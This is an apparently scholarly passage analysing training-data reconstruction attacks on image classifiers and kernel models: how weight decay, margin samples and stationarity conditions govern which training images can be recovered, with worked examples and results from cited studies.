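In a classifier, the margin samples are also the samples with the highest loss, because the logistic loss falls as the output margin rises. Under both logistic loss and squared error, the samples that are reconstructed are those with large coefficients in the sum that makes up the weights. With weight decay, a sample's coefficient is proportional to the slope of its loss. Under squared error, an image that the network misses by 0.1 therefore has ten times the coefficient of one that it misses by 0.01. The logistic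 loss concentrates the coefficients much more sharply, because its slope falls exponentially with the output margin.

Kernel regression provides a case in which nearly every training sample can have a substantial coefficient. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the trained model has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Here the coefficients αᵢ may be positive or negative. For regression without a penalty on the weights, they are the entries of K⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training samples and y is the list of labels. This formula does not force the coefficients of confidently predicted samples to zero.

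In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) attacked kernel models without seeing their parameters. They queried the model on other images and searched for a set of inputs and coefficients that reproduced its outputs. They proved that, for a broad family of kernels and with enough queries, any exact solution contains every training sample whose coefficient in the model is non-zero. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the proof requires about 1.5 million queries.

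In practice, they recovered 77% of 500 CIFAR-10 images from a model with a Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by e^(−γ‖x − x′‖). They counted an image as recovered at a threshold equivalent to an SSIM of 0.4. Searching for 700 inputs instead of 500 raised the share to 96.6%. The models are too different from neural networks for a direct comparison with the 8% ceiling, but they show that a training sample can be recoverable without being on a margin, provided its coefficient is not negligible. In a neural network classifier trained towards a KKT point, only margin samples have such a coefficient.

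A non-zero coefficient did not guarantee recovery. On the same 500 images, Barzilai and colleagues recovered 62% with a Gaussian kernel, 24% with a cubic one and under 5% with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide neural networks. Their theorem also covers the neural tangent kernel, so the model's outputs determined the training images in principle, but the search rarely found them.

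### Margin samples that do not come back

The largest network that Buzaglo and colleagues attacked is the clearest case of margin samples that the attack does not reconstruct well. It has two hidden layers of 10,000 units, and they trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 50 from each of the 100 classes. In their plot, most of the training images lie on or close to the margin, but only a few dozen, roughly 1% of the training set, have a reconstruction with an SSIM above 0.4.

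The network's roughly 132 million weights give far more equations than the roughly 15 million unknowns in 5,000 images and their multipliers, so a shortage of equations is not the reason. The 0.4 threshold may be partly responsible, because reconstructions from this network were generally poorer than those from smaller training sets, and a modest loss of quality across many images can push most of them below a fixed threshold. Buzaglo and colleagues took the plot as a sign that many more images might be recoverable, possibly at better quality. But a sample on the margin need not have a large multiplier, so the evidence is also compatible with a less worrying reading, in which many of these samples have multipliers so small that they contribute little to the weights.

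Being on the margin is not enough for the attack to recover a sample. Every network has at least one margin sample, since some sample must have the smallest output margin, yet the attack recovers nothing from some networks. These include networks with standard initialisation and no weight decay, and some convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. Buzaglo and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with weight decay, varying the filter width from 3 pixels to 32, the full width of the image. They recovered images from networks with small filters and with full-width ones, but at some sizes in between they recovered none from many networks. Full-width filters make the first layer an ordinary fully connected one, which explains why recovery worked there, but the researchers had no explanation for the failures at intermediate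 sizes.

For some architectures, the stationarity condition does not determine the individual training images. Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input, for which the condition depends on the training images only through the matrix Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Suppose two margin samples of the same class have equal multipliers and lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their joint contribution to the matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. The points (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would make the same contribution, as would any other pair of perpendicular points at distance 1 from the origin. An attack based on stationarity alone therefore could not locate the two samples, even though both are on the margin with positive multipliers.

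For ReLU networks, the search itself is a demonstrated weakness of the attack. Shen and colleagues ran the attack of Haim and colleagues on a network trained on 500 images and tracked both the objective and the image quality. The objective fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved early on and then got worse as the search continued.

Their remedy was to split a candidate in two when the search stalled. The two copies share the original's multiplier and move apart slightly, in a direction chosen to lower the objective. This improved the reconstructions from the 500-image network. In a second experiment, on networks trained on 100 images, they applied splitting to a related attack that also uses the network's initial weights. Among 25 CIFAR-10 images that passed a quality threshold before or after splitting, 21 had a higher SSIM afterwards. The images that improved were mostly those the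 attack had already recovered fairly well, while the poorly reconstructed ones changed little. Better optimisation can therefore improve partial recoveries, but these experiments do not show that it would recover the many margin samples that the attack misses.

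## What does weight decay change in the equations the attack relies on?

Without weight decay, the weights satisfy the stationarity condition only in the limit of infinite training, and only under the assumptions of the max-margin theorem. With weight decay, a very similar condition holds wherever training converges. Buzaglo and colleagues derived this condition to attack regression networks, then used it to explain why weight decay made their classifiers more vulnerable to reconstruction, an effect they had reported in an earlier paper without the derivation.

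### Setting the gradient to zero

Let ℓ′ᵢ be the derivative of sample i's loss with respect to the network's output on that sample. By the chain rule, the sum of the losses has the gradient Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) with respect to the weights. Training comes to rest where this cancels the penalty's gradient, λθ:

Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) + λθ = 0.

Rearranging gives

θ = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

The weights are again a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training samples. For a sample labelled +1, raising the output lowers the loss, so ℓ′ᵢ is negative and the minus sign makes the sample's coefficient positive. Buzaglo and colleagues omit the minus sign when they define the coefficient, which reverses every sample's contribution. This does not affect their attack, because it searches for the coefficients and lets them take either sign.

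For the logistic loss, ℓ′ᵢ = −yᵢσ(−qᵢ), where qᵢ is the output margin and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Substituting this gives

θ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with αᵢ = σ(−qᵢ)/λ.

The first part is identical to the stationarity condition of the max-margin problem, but the second part is new. σ(−qᵢ) is the factor gᵢ that scales sample i's contribution to the change in the weights during gradient flow. When training converges, the samples' contributions together balance the weight decay term λθ, so dividing each gᵢ by λ gives that sample's multiplier.

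### Multipliers that fall smoothly

In the max-margin problem, the multiplier of a margin sample is an unknown non-negative number, and the multiplier of every other sample is zero. With weight decay, the output margin and λ determine every multiplier. The table gives the values for λ = 0.001. Its last column assumes weights scaled so that the smallest output margin is 1.

| Output margin | Multiplier with weight decay | Relative to margin 1 | Multiplier in the max-margin problem |
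|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268.9 | 100% | zero or positive |
| 3 | 47.4 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 5 | 6.69 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.02% | 0 |

No multiplier is exactly zero, so every training sample contributes to the weights, but a sample's contribution quickly becomes negligible as its output margin grows. Beyond a margin of about 3, each further unit divides the multiplier by roughly 2.7, and a sample with margin 10 has about 1/5,900 of the multiplier of a sample with margin 1.

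The multipliers also have an upper limit of 1/λ, which is 1,000 here, because σ is always below 1. Only badly misclassified samples come close. A sample with an output margin of −2, for example, has a multiplier of 881.

If the margins stayed fixed, changing λ would scale all the multipliers equally. Changing λ alters their relative sizes only because it also changes the margins at the end of training.

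Statisticians already knew this contrast from simpler models. *Kernel Logistic Regression and the Import Vector Machine* (Zhu and Hastie, 2005) compares the support vector machine with kernel logistic regression, which replaces the support vector machine's loss with the logistic loss. The support vector machine's loss is flat once a sample's margin exceeds 1, so many of the model's coefficients can be zero. The logistic loss is never flat, and all the coefficients in kernel logistic regression are non-zero.

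A sample can have a non-zero coefficient even if the classifier would be nearly the same without it. On 200 simulated points, Zhu and Hastie approximated the logistic model using only 19 of them and obtained an almost identical decision boundary. The support vector machine had 130 support vectors on the same data.

### Fewer assumptions

The derivation uses only the fact that the gradient of the regularised loss is zero, so it avoids most of the assumptions of the max-margin theorem.

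The equation does not require the network to be homogeneous, so it also covers networks with bias terms in every layer or with skip connections. It also holds when the network misclassifies some training images, because the formula gives those samples multipliers too. Buzaglo and colleagues reconstructed images from networks that still made errors on their training sets, a case that the theorem excludes.

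The equation also holds at weights of finite length, whereas the max-margin theorem describes weights that grow forever. Under weight decay, we can bound the length of the best weights by comparing them with all-zero weights. A network with all-zero weights has no penalty and outputs zero for every image, so its loss is about 0.69 per sample, or 69.3 for 100 samples. The best weights must have a combined loss and penalty no higher than this, so their penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², cannot exceed 69.3. With λ = 0.001, ‖θ‖² is at most about 138,600.

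The equation still depends on two conditions. The gradient must exist, which can fail for a ReLU network if some unit's input is exactly zero. The penalty must also apply to the weight in question, because the equation holds separately for each weight and only for those that training penalises.

### An attack for any loss

Nothing in the derivation requires a classification loss. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore replaced the earlier objective with a more general one:

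‖θ − Σᵢ αᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + (prior).

Each αᵢ now includes the label, so it can be negative. The search treats each αᵢ as a free number, so the attacker does not need to know λ or the loss function used in training. But this ignores the formula that ties each αᵢ to the network's output on the same image. An attacker who knew λ and the loss could use that formula to compute αᵢ for any candidate image instead of searching for it.

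For the squared error (Φ − y)², the coefficient is αᵢ = 2(yᵢ − Φ(θ; xᵢ))/λ. With λ = 0.001, an output of 0.99 on an image labelled 1 gives a coefficient of 20, and an output of exactly 1 gives zero. If the network fitted every image exactly, every coefficient would be zero, and by the equation so would every weight. A network with nonzero weights that has converged under weight decay must therefore miss some of its targets slightly, and these errors link its weights to its training images through the coefficients.

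Buzaglo and colleagues used the same objective for the two other regression losses they tried. The first raises the absolute error r to the power 2.5, which gives a coefficient of size 2.5r^1.5/λ. The second, the Huber loss, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the coefficient stops growing once the error passes a threshold.

Buzaglo and colleagues note that there is no precise account of which solution a nonlinear network reaches when trained with the squared loss, so such an equation for regression could not have come from implicit bias.

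### The same equation as an explanation of predictions

Five years earlier, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had used the same equation for a different purpose. They wanted to explain a network's prediction by pointing to the training samples responsible for it. They penalised only the last layer, whose weights multiply a list of features f(x) that the earlier layers compute from the input. For a network with one output, setting the gradient to zero gives the last-layer weights as Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ), so the output on a new input x is

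Φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(x), with αᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/(2λn).

This equation includes the minus sign. The factor 2n appears because the loss is averaged over n samples and the penalty is λ times the squared length, without the ½. Each term in the sum is one training sample's contribution to the prediction. In one example, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training samples that counted most strongly against "antelope" included pictures of an antelope beside another animal, labelled as the other animal.

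Yeh and colleagues compute coefficients for known training samples, whereas the attacker uses known weights to search for the samples. The layer also matters because the last-layer equation contains only features, while the first-layer equation contains the images themselves.

Their experiments show that the equation can hold almost exactly in a larger network, at least in one layer. They took a VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10, and refitted its last layer with λ = 0.001 to reproduce the original outputs. The predictions rebuilt from the sum over training samples had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual predictions. This required reaching a stationary point with high precision, and they recommend using a more exact optimiser after ordinary training. Such precision is much easier to reach for one layer than for a whole network, because the problem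 has no false minima when the earlier layers are fixed.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the method as more numerically stable than influence functions, a rival technique for tracing predictions to training data, but lists its restriction to the final layer as a drawback. Reconstruction needs the equation to hold in the first layer, which the VGG-16 result does not show.

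### When λ tends to zero

The two stationarity conditions coincide in the limit as the weight decay strength λ tends to zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved this for linear classifiers in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. If the training data are linearly separable, the direction of the weights that minimise the regularised loss tends to the direction that maximises the smallest margin.

Their proof depends on how fast the loss falls as margins grow. As λ shrinks, the weights grow without limit, and the samples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. Suppose that, per unit of weight length, direction A gives a smallest margin of 1 and direction B gives 0.9. With 500 samples and the exponential loss e^(−q), weights of length t have a total loss of at most 500e^(−t) in direction A and at least e^(−0.9t) in direction B. Once t exceeds about 62, A has the lower loss, however large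 B's margins are on the other 499 samples. The logistic loss behaves the same way at large margins. A loss that falls only like 1/q does not guarantee this, because a slightly smaller margin never makes a sample's loss overwhelmingly larger.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extended the result to homogeneous networks of any depth and width. They proved that when the weights of the network with the lowest regularised loss are rescaled to length 1, its smallest margin tends to the largest value the architecture allows as λ tends to zero. The theorem covers only this global minimum, which gradient descent may not find in a deep network.

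The four-weight network that illustrated the KKT conditions, a·max(0, wx) − b·max(0, −ux), also shows how the limit is reached. Its positive samples are at x = 2 and x = 3, and its negative sample is at x = −1. With weight decay, the minimum has a = w and b = u. By the stationarity condition, the multiplier at x = −1 must then be 1, and twice the multiplier at x = 2 plus three times the multiplier at x = 3 must equal 1. Combining this with αᵢ = σ(−qᵢ)/λ gives the following solutions.

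| λ | Output margins at x = 2, 3, −1 | Multipliers at x = 2, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.23, 4.84, 2.20 | 0.38, 0.079, 1 |
| 0.001 | 7.63, 11.45, 6.91 | 0.484, 0.011, 1 |
| 0.000001 | 14.51, 21.76, 13.82 | 0.4995, 0.0004, 1 |
| max-margin problem | 1, 1.5, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 |

As λ falls, the sample at x = 3 loses its influence and the multipliers approach their max-margin values. The margins converge more slowly. The samples at 2 and −1 have equal margins in the max-margin solution, but these margins still differ by about 10% at λ = 0.001 and 5% at λ = 0.000001.

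Very long training without weight decay and exact minimisation with very weak weight decay can therefore produce weights that point in the same direction. For linear classifiers, *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that if either method converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. The proof covers a wide class of losses, including the logistic. For homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li took the result on weak weight decay as a hint that gradient descent might also reach a max-margin direction, but they proved only that it converges to KKT points.

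### Why a small gradient means more with weight decay

In practice, training stops after a finite time, when the gradient is small. Buzaglo and colleagues argue that a small gradient gives information about the weights only when training includes weight decay.

Without weight decay, the gradient can be tiny far from any KKT point. If a three-layer homogeneous network classifies every sample with a margin of at least 2, doubling all its weights raises the smallest margin to at least 16 and reduces each sample's contribution to the gradient by a factor of more than 260,000. The direction of the weights doesn't change, so the network is no closer to satisfying the KKT conditions. Scaling up the weights in this way can make the gradient arbitrarily small for any direction that separates the training data.

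With weight decay, the size of the remaining gradient directly measures the error in the stationarity condition. If G is the gradient of the regularised loss, then

θ − Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) = G/λ.

When G is zero, the condition holds exactly. Otherwise the error is G divided by λ, so it is small relative to θ only when the gradient is small compared with λ‖θ‖. A gradient of length 0.00001 leaves an error of length 0.01 when λ = 0.001, but 10 when λ = 0.000001. With very weak weight decay, training must therefore bring the gradient much closer to zero before the equation becomes useful to an attacker.

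Buzaglo and colleagues show how slow convergence can be without weight decay by citing *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020), which analyses diagonal linear networks. These are linear classifiers in which each coefficient is the difference between two weights, each raised to the power of the depth D. Under the exponential loss, a network with large initial weights starts in the kernel regime, where it behaves like a linear model built on its initial gradients. There it separates the data without approaching the KKT point that it will eventually reach. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the network leaves this regime only when the training loss has fallen to about e^(−cs^D), where s is the scale of the initial weights and c is a constant.

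The losses required are extremely small. With three data points and a depth-2 model, an initial scale of 100 requires a loss of about 10^(−8700) to begin leaving the kernel regime. Even with an initial scale of 1, coming close to the limit requires a loss of about 10^(−434), which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent. The CIFAR-10 network that Haim and colleagues attacked ended training with a loss of about 0.000004.

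The theorems in this work concern the limit of large initial weights, although Buzaglo and colleagues describe it as proving that small initial weights speed up convergence to the KKT point. The evidence for small weights comes from simulations, in which smaller initial weights and greater depth both helped. Moroshko and colleagues warn that weights that start too close to zero move away from zero slowly. The work supports the idea that the scale of initialisation governs convergence, but it does not give a convergence rate for the ReLU networks under attack.

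An experiment by Lyu and Li with an image classifier supports this. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST without weight decay and tracked its smallest margin, normalised for the length of the weights. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and was still rising slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a loss below 10^(−800). Training at a constant learning rate had therefore stopped far short of the margin the network could reach.

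Wei and colleagues tested weight decay by training two-layer networks with and without it on 200 synthetic samples, for 20,000 steps from large initial weights. Both versions fitted the training data within about 50 steps. By the end, the networks with weight decay had larger normalised margins and had moved further from their initial state, whereas the others had stayed in the kernel regime.

Even with weight decay, the network must still train for a long time. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a smooth homogeneous network with large initial weights and weak weight decay stays in the kernel regime until a training time of about (1/λ) log s, where s is the initial scale, and then moves abruptly towards a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Before the switch, the network already classifies every training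 sample correctly, but its weights still point almost exactly in their initial direction because weight decay has not yet erased the initial weights. The gradient is then about as large as λθ, so the stationarity condition fails almost completely.

The delay can be long. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97, with a weight decay of 0.0001. The network classified every training example correctly within a million steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near chance until it had trained for about ten times as long. With stronger weight decay, accuracy on new examples rose sooner, but weight decay that was too strong prevented the network from fitting the training data at all.

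Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show that the equation holds. Buzaglo and colleagues trained for a million epochs to make convergence likely, but they don't report how large the remaining gradient was. Their successful reconstructions are indirect evidence that it was small enough.

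## Why would weight decay put more samples on the margin, and when would it stop helping the attacker?

Buzaglo and colleagues observed that some strengths of weight decay left more training samples on the margin. In their earlier paper, they wrote that weight decay "pushes" samples there. Their theory explains only why the stationarity condition holds, and neither paper derives the increase in margin samples. Part of an explanation follows from the training equations, and related theory suggests more.

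### A balance between weight decay and the loss

With weight decay, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate Σⱼ gⱼ yⱼ ∇Φ(θ; xⱼ) − λθ. In a homogeneous network, the output margin of sample i therefore changes at the rate

dqᵢ/dt = Σⱼ gⱼ yᵢyⱼ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)·∇Φ(θ; xⱼ) − λLqᵢ.

The last term uses Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, ∇Φ·θ = LΦ, so weight decay lowers all the margins by the same percentage per unit of time. In a three-layer network with λ = 0.001, a margin of 10 falls at a rate of 0.03 and a margin of 1 at a rate of 0.003. On its own, weight decay would leave the ratios between margins unchanged.

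The sum over samples raises the margins, and raises low margins more than high ones. A sample's contribution to its own margin is gᵢ times the squared length of its gradient, and gᵢ is 0.27 at a margin of 1 but only 0.000045 at a margin of 10. When a sample's margin is high, weight decay lowers it more and the sample's own loss barely raises it, so the margin falls until the two terms balance.

This equation is exact for gradient flow wherever the gradients exist, but it doesn't prove that all margins end up equal, because samples also affect one another. Similar pictures of trucks have similar gradients, so a weight change that raises the margin of one raises the others too. A typical truck can therefore keep a high margin even when its own gᵢ is negligible. In the earlier four-weight network, the sample at x = 3 has 1.5 times the margin of the sample at x = 2 for every λ, because the output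 is linear on that side of the boundary. Margins can become equal only if the network can adjust them separately.

### An example with orthogonal samples

Separate adjustment is easiest in a linear model whose training samples are orthogonal, since moving the weights along one sample leaves the other margins unchanged. The following example is elementary algebra, not a published result. With weight decay and a summed logistic loss, the multiplier of each sample is σ(−q)/λ. If a sample has length r, its margin is its multiplier times r², so

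q(1 + e^q) = r²/λ.

The table compares a sample with r² = 1 and one with r² = 4.

| λ | Margin, r² = 1 | Margin, r² = 4 | Ratio of margins | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 6.43 | 1.23 | 5.25, 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 1.63, 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.18 | 3.7 | 0.049, 0.045 |

Weak weight decay leaves the margins nearly equal because q grows only about as fast as the logarithm of r²/λ, so a fourfold difference in r² has little effect. Strong decay instead keeps the margins close to zero, where the logistic loss has almost the same slope for every sample. The multipliers are then nearly equal, so every sample enters the weights with about the same coefficient. Each margin is about r²/(2λ), so the ratio between the margins approaches 4.

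However, long training without weight decay also equalises the margins in this example. Starting from zero weights, gradient flow gives q + e^q = 1 + r²t at time t. A million steps with a learning rate of 0.01 correspond to t = 10,000, when the two margins are 9.21 and 10.60, a ratio of 1.15. They are closer to equal than with λ = 0.001.

Starting from non-zero weights hardly changes this. Suppose two samples with r² = 1 begin with margins of 3 and −3. By t = 10,000 their margins differ by less than 0.003, even without weight decay. The linear example therefore shows that many samples can lie on the margin under weak decay, but it gives no reason to expect more than under long training without decay. If weight decay helps the attacker in this example, it must do so in some other way.

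### Erasing the initial weights

In a three-weight model from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), weight decay also turns the weights toward the training sample. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and has a single training sample, x = (1, 1, 1), with target 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly. Without weight decay, a model that starts at (2, −1, 0.5) moves to (2.5, −0.5, 1) and stops there, so its weights still contain most of the random starting point. With weak weight decay, it first reaches a perfect fit and then moves along the set of perfect fits to approximately (1, 1, 1), the shortest solution, which points in the direction of the training sample.

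The same separation exists in a neural network. Each gradient step multiplies the current weights by 1 − ηλ and adds a weighted sum of gradients at the training samples. After T steps, the weights are therefore

(1 − ηλ)^T θ₀ + a weighted sum of all the gradients added during training,

where θ₀ is the initial weight vector. In a fully connected first layer, each unit's gradient is a weighted sum of training images, so its weight vector at any point in training is exactly some remnant of its initial noise plus a blend of training images. This holds with or without weight decay and needs no convergence theorem. The remnant is the part that hampers the attack.

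The table gives the fraction of the initial weights that remains after a million steps, at the learning rates Buzaglo and colleagues used for two-class (0.01) and multiclass (0.5) networks.

| λ | Remaining at η = 0.01 | Remaining at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.0001 | 37% | practically none |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 61% |

At η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the remaining contribution of the initial weights halves about every 69,000 steps. Without weight decay, that contribution never shrinks and only becomes a smaller share of the total as the learned weights grow. In the linear example this growth is logarithmic, so the learned weight along a sample of length 1 is 9.2 after a million steps and would take about ten billion steps to double. Weights grow even more slowly in deeper homogeneous networks.

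The calculation also helps explain why the attack, without weight decay, depended on initial first-layer weights roughly 250 times smaller than standard ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay with λ of about 0.00055 shrinks standard initial weights by the same factor over a million steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights in every layer, whereas Haim and colleagues reduced only those in the first.

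The initial weights still have some effect after they are removed, because they influenced which units respond to which images. The stationarity condition may still not hold either, because the accumulated sum contains gradients from earlier in training, while the attack computes all gradients at the final weights. Weight decay also shrinks the contribution of these old gradients. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, a gradient added 100,000 steps before the end counts for 37% of its original size, and one added 500,000 steps before the end counts for less than 1%. The accumulated sum therefore approaches the one in the stationarity condition if the network changes little over the last few hundred thousand steps.

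### The delayed move to a max-margin solution

This gradual erasure also drives the delayed move from the kernel regime to a max-margin solution, which Lyu and colleagues use to explain grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data correctly only much later. Until the move, the weights stay close to se^(−λt) times a fixed initial vector, where s is the initial scale.

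The network can still fit its data because the large weights amplify small changes in direction. In a network with L layers, the amplification is proportional to (se^(−λt))^L. At time (1/λ) log s, se^(−λt) has fallen to about 1. Small changes in direction are then no longer enough to fit the data, and the move begins.

The network also has margin samples before this move, while it is still in the kernel regime. Lyu and colleagues proved that it then acts as a max-margin classifier whose features are the network's gradients at initialisation. The weighted sum over those margin samples describes how the weights have changed since initialisation, so it does not match the final weights that the attacker tries to reproduce. Buzaglo and colleagues mention an attack designed for this regime, but it requires the attacker to know the initial weights.

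The timing in Lyu and colleagues' experiment on modular addition fits the erasure calculation. With their learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, 82% of the initial contribution remained after a million steps, when the network had fitted only its training examples. After ten million steps, around when accuracy on new examples jumped, 14% remained. Larger initial weights delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised perfectly, but the transition was not sharp.

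The theorem uses the exponential loss instead of the logistic, excludes ReLU networks, and assumes that the initial outputs are zero. It applies in a limit where the initial scale grows and weight decay weakens together. It supports the claim that weight decay makes the move to a max-margin solution happen earlier, but it does not cover the number of samples on the margin, so it can't show that weight decay puts more of them there.

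Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for other losses. As λ tends to zero, the weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay and settle on a set of solutions. At a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The theorem assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly. It can apply to networks trained with squared error, where weight decay matters even more because a regression network trained without it can stop at the first perfect fit it reaches, with much of the noise from its initial weights remaining.

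Moving to a max-margin solution, which suits an attacker, can make a network generalise better or worse. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task with 32 training points on which a network's accuracy on new data first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% after the move, a decline they call misgrokking.

### When most samples can share the margin

In *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) derive a simple, exact test for whether every training sample is a support vector of a linear classifier. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the training samples. The test assumes that K is invertible and remains so when any one sample is removed. Solving Kβ = y gives the coefficients that would make every output margin exactly 1. Every sample is a support vector if and only if each βᵢ has the same sign as its label, so that all the multipliers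 yᵢβᵢ are positive.

Two positive samples at (1, 0) and (2, 1) fail the test because giving both a margin of 1 would require multipliers of 3 and −1. The max-margin solution is instead w = (1, 0), which gives margins of 1 and 2, so only the first sample is a support vector. Orthogonal samples always pass, because K is then diagonal and each multiplier is 1/r².

Random samples in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so they tend to pass as well. Hsu and colleagues proved this for data with independent coordinates, using two measures of effective dimension. One is the sum of the coordinate variances divided by the largest variance. The other is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the first is well above n log n and the second is well above n, all n training samples are very likely to be support vectors.

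Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved a matching lower bound in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* and found a sharp transition for Gaussian data. Hsu and colleagues place the transition at around 2n log n dimensions for n samples, which is about 920 dimensions for 100 samples and 6,200 for 500.

A network with four million weights has four million gradient coordinates, but that number can be a misleading guide to how many samples lie on the margin. Hsu and colleagues compare two classifiers, each fitted to 32 points with about 33,000 features of the same kind but scaled differently. In the first, two measures of effective dimension were 108 and 22, and all 32 points were support vectors. In the second, the measures were 3.2 and 2.2, and only 18 points were support vectors. Photographs of similar objects produce correlated gradients,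 so their effective dimension could be much lower than the number of weights, but Buzaglo and colleagues do not report it.

The theory may also explain why larger training sets do not yield many more reconstructions. Hsu and colleagues quote an earlier asymptotic result that, for Gaussian data with many more samples than dimensions, the fraction of samples that are support vectors is about 0.952d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. The number of support vectors is therefore about 0.952d, however many samples there are. This resembles Buzaglo and colleagues' hypothesis that a network needs a roughly fixed number of support vectors, although networks trained on larger sets may also learn gradients of higher effective dimension.

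None of these linear results requires weight decay. They show that a max-margin solution can have most of its samples on the margin, and a linear classifier trained without weight decay eventually reaches the same solution. In a network, weight decay could make a further difference by changing the features the layers compute.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies such a change. In neural collapse, all training samples of a class end up with almost the same features in the last hidden layer. The final layer then gives them almost the same outputs, so their output margins are nearly equal. If the classes are also arranged symmetrically, nearly the whole training set lies on the margin.

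Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent with weak weight decay makes the features within each class collapse in a certain type of deep network. Training first reaches a low error, in a time of order log(1/λ). Then, over a time of order 1/λ, weight decay balances neighbouring linear layers, so that their weight matrices have matching scales in matching directions. After that, the features in the last hidden layer can barely vary without changing the output. Since the outputs already agree within each class, the features must nearly agree too.

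The theorem applies to networks that end in at least two linear layers and whose first layer has at least as many units as there are training samples. It also requires smooth activations and a special initialisation. The networks under attack use ReLU units and have only one linear layer at the end.

A more serious limitation is that Jacot and colleagues use the squared loss. Fitting the labels under this loss already gives all samples of a class nearly the same output, so the equal margins come from the loss, and weight decay adds only the collapse of the features. They also cite proofs that neural collapse is optimal under the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass form of the logistic loss. Those proofs treat each sample's features as free variables, which again assumes that the network can adjust every sample separately. Neural collapse therefore makes an increase in margin samples plausible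 but doesn't prove it for the classifiers that Buzaglo and colleagues attacked.

Even if weight decay puts more samples on the margin, each may become harder to recover. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with θ gives ‖θ‖² = L Σᵢ αᵢqᵢ. For a given weight length and smallest margin, the multipliers of the margin samples therefore have a fixed total, so doubling the number of margin samples halves their average multiplier.

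### Too much decay and the predicted peak

In the linear example, strong weight decay shrinks the margins gradually. In a deeper network it can reduce the weights to zero abruptly. Take the three-layer network Φ(x) = abc·x with one positive training sample at x = 1. At any non-zero resting point the three weights have the same size v, and the balance between the loss and weight decay requires

λ = v/(1 + e^(v³)).

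The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.30, so for any larger λ the only stationary point is the all-zero network. Just below this limit, the network can still settle at an output margin of about 0.5, but just above it the margin drops to zero. The all-zero network satisfies the stationarity condition exactly but contains no information about the training sample.

Weaker decay can also produce this outcome if the initial weights are too small. With λ = 0.1, the weights shrink to zero whenever all three start at the same value below about 0.2. Small initial weights help an attacker when there is no weight decay, but with decay they may stop the network from learning at all.

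Lyu and colleagues' network failed to fit its training data under strong weight decay. They note that this agrees with *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020), which also reports simple relations between a network's performance, the strength of the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Together, these effects should make reconstruction peak at intermediate strengths of weight decay. If λ is too small, much of the initial noise remains. If it is too large, the network underfits, its margins spread apart and its weights may collapse to zero. The number of good reconstructions should begin to rise once ηλT reaches a few units. For Buzaglo and colleagues' two-class networks, that means a λ of a few ten-thousandths. For their ten-class networks, which were trained with a learning rate 50 times higher, it means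 about 0.00001. The upper limit on λ is harder to predict because it depends on the architecture and the data.

Longer training should also affect the two ends of the λ range differently. With ten times as many steps, a λ ten times smaller should erase just as much of the initial weights, but extra steps should not help when λ is so large that the network's only stationary point is zero. An experiment that varied λ and the number of steps separately could therefore distinguish the effect of erasing the initial weights from a direct effect of weight decay on the margins.

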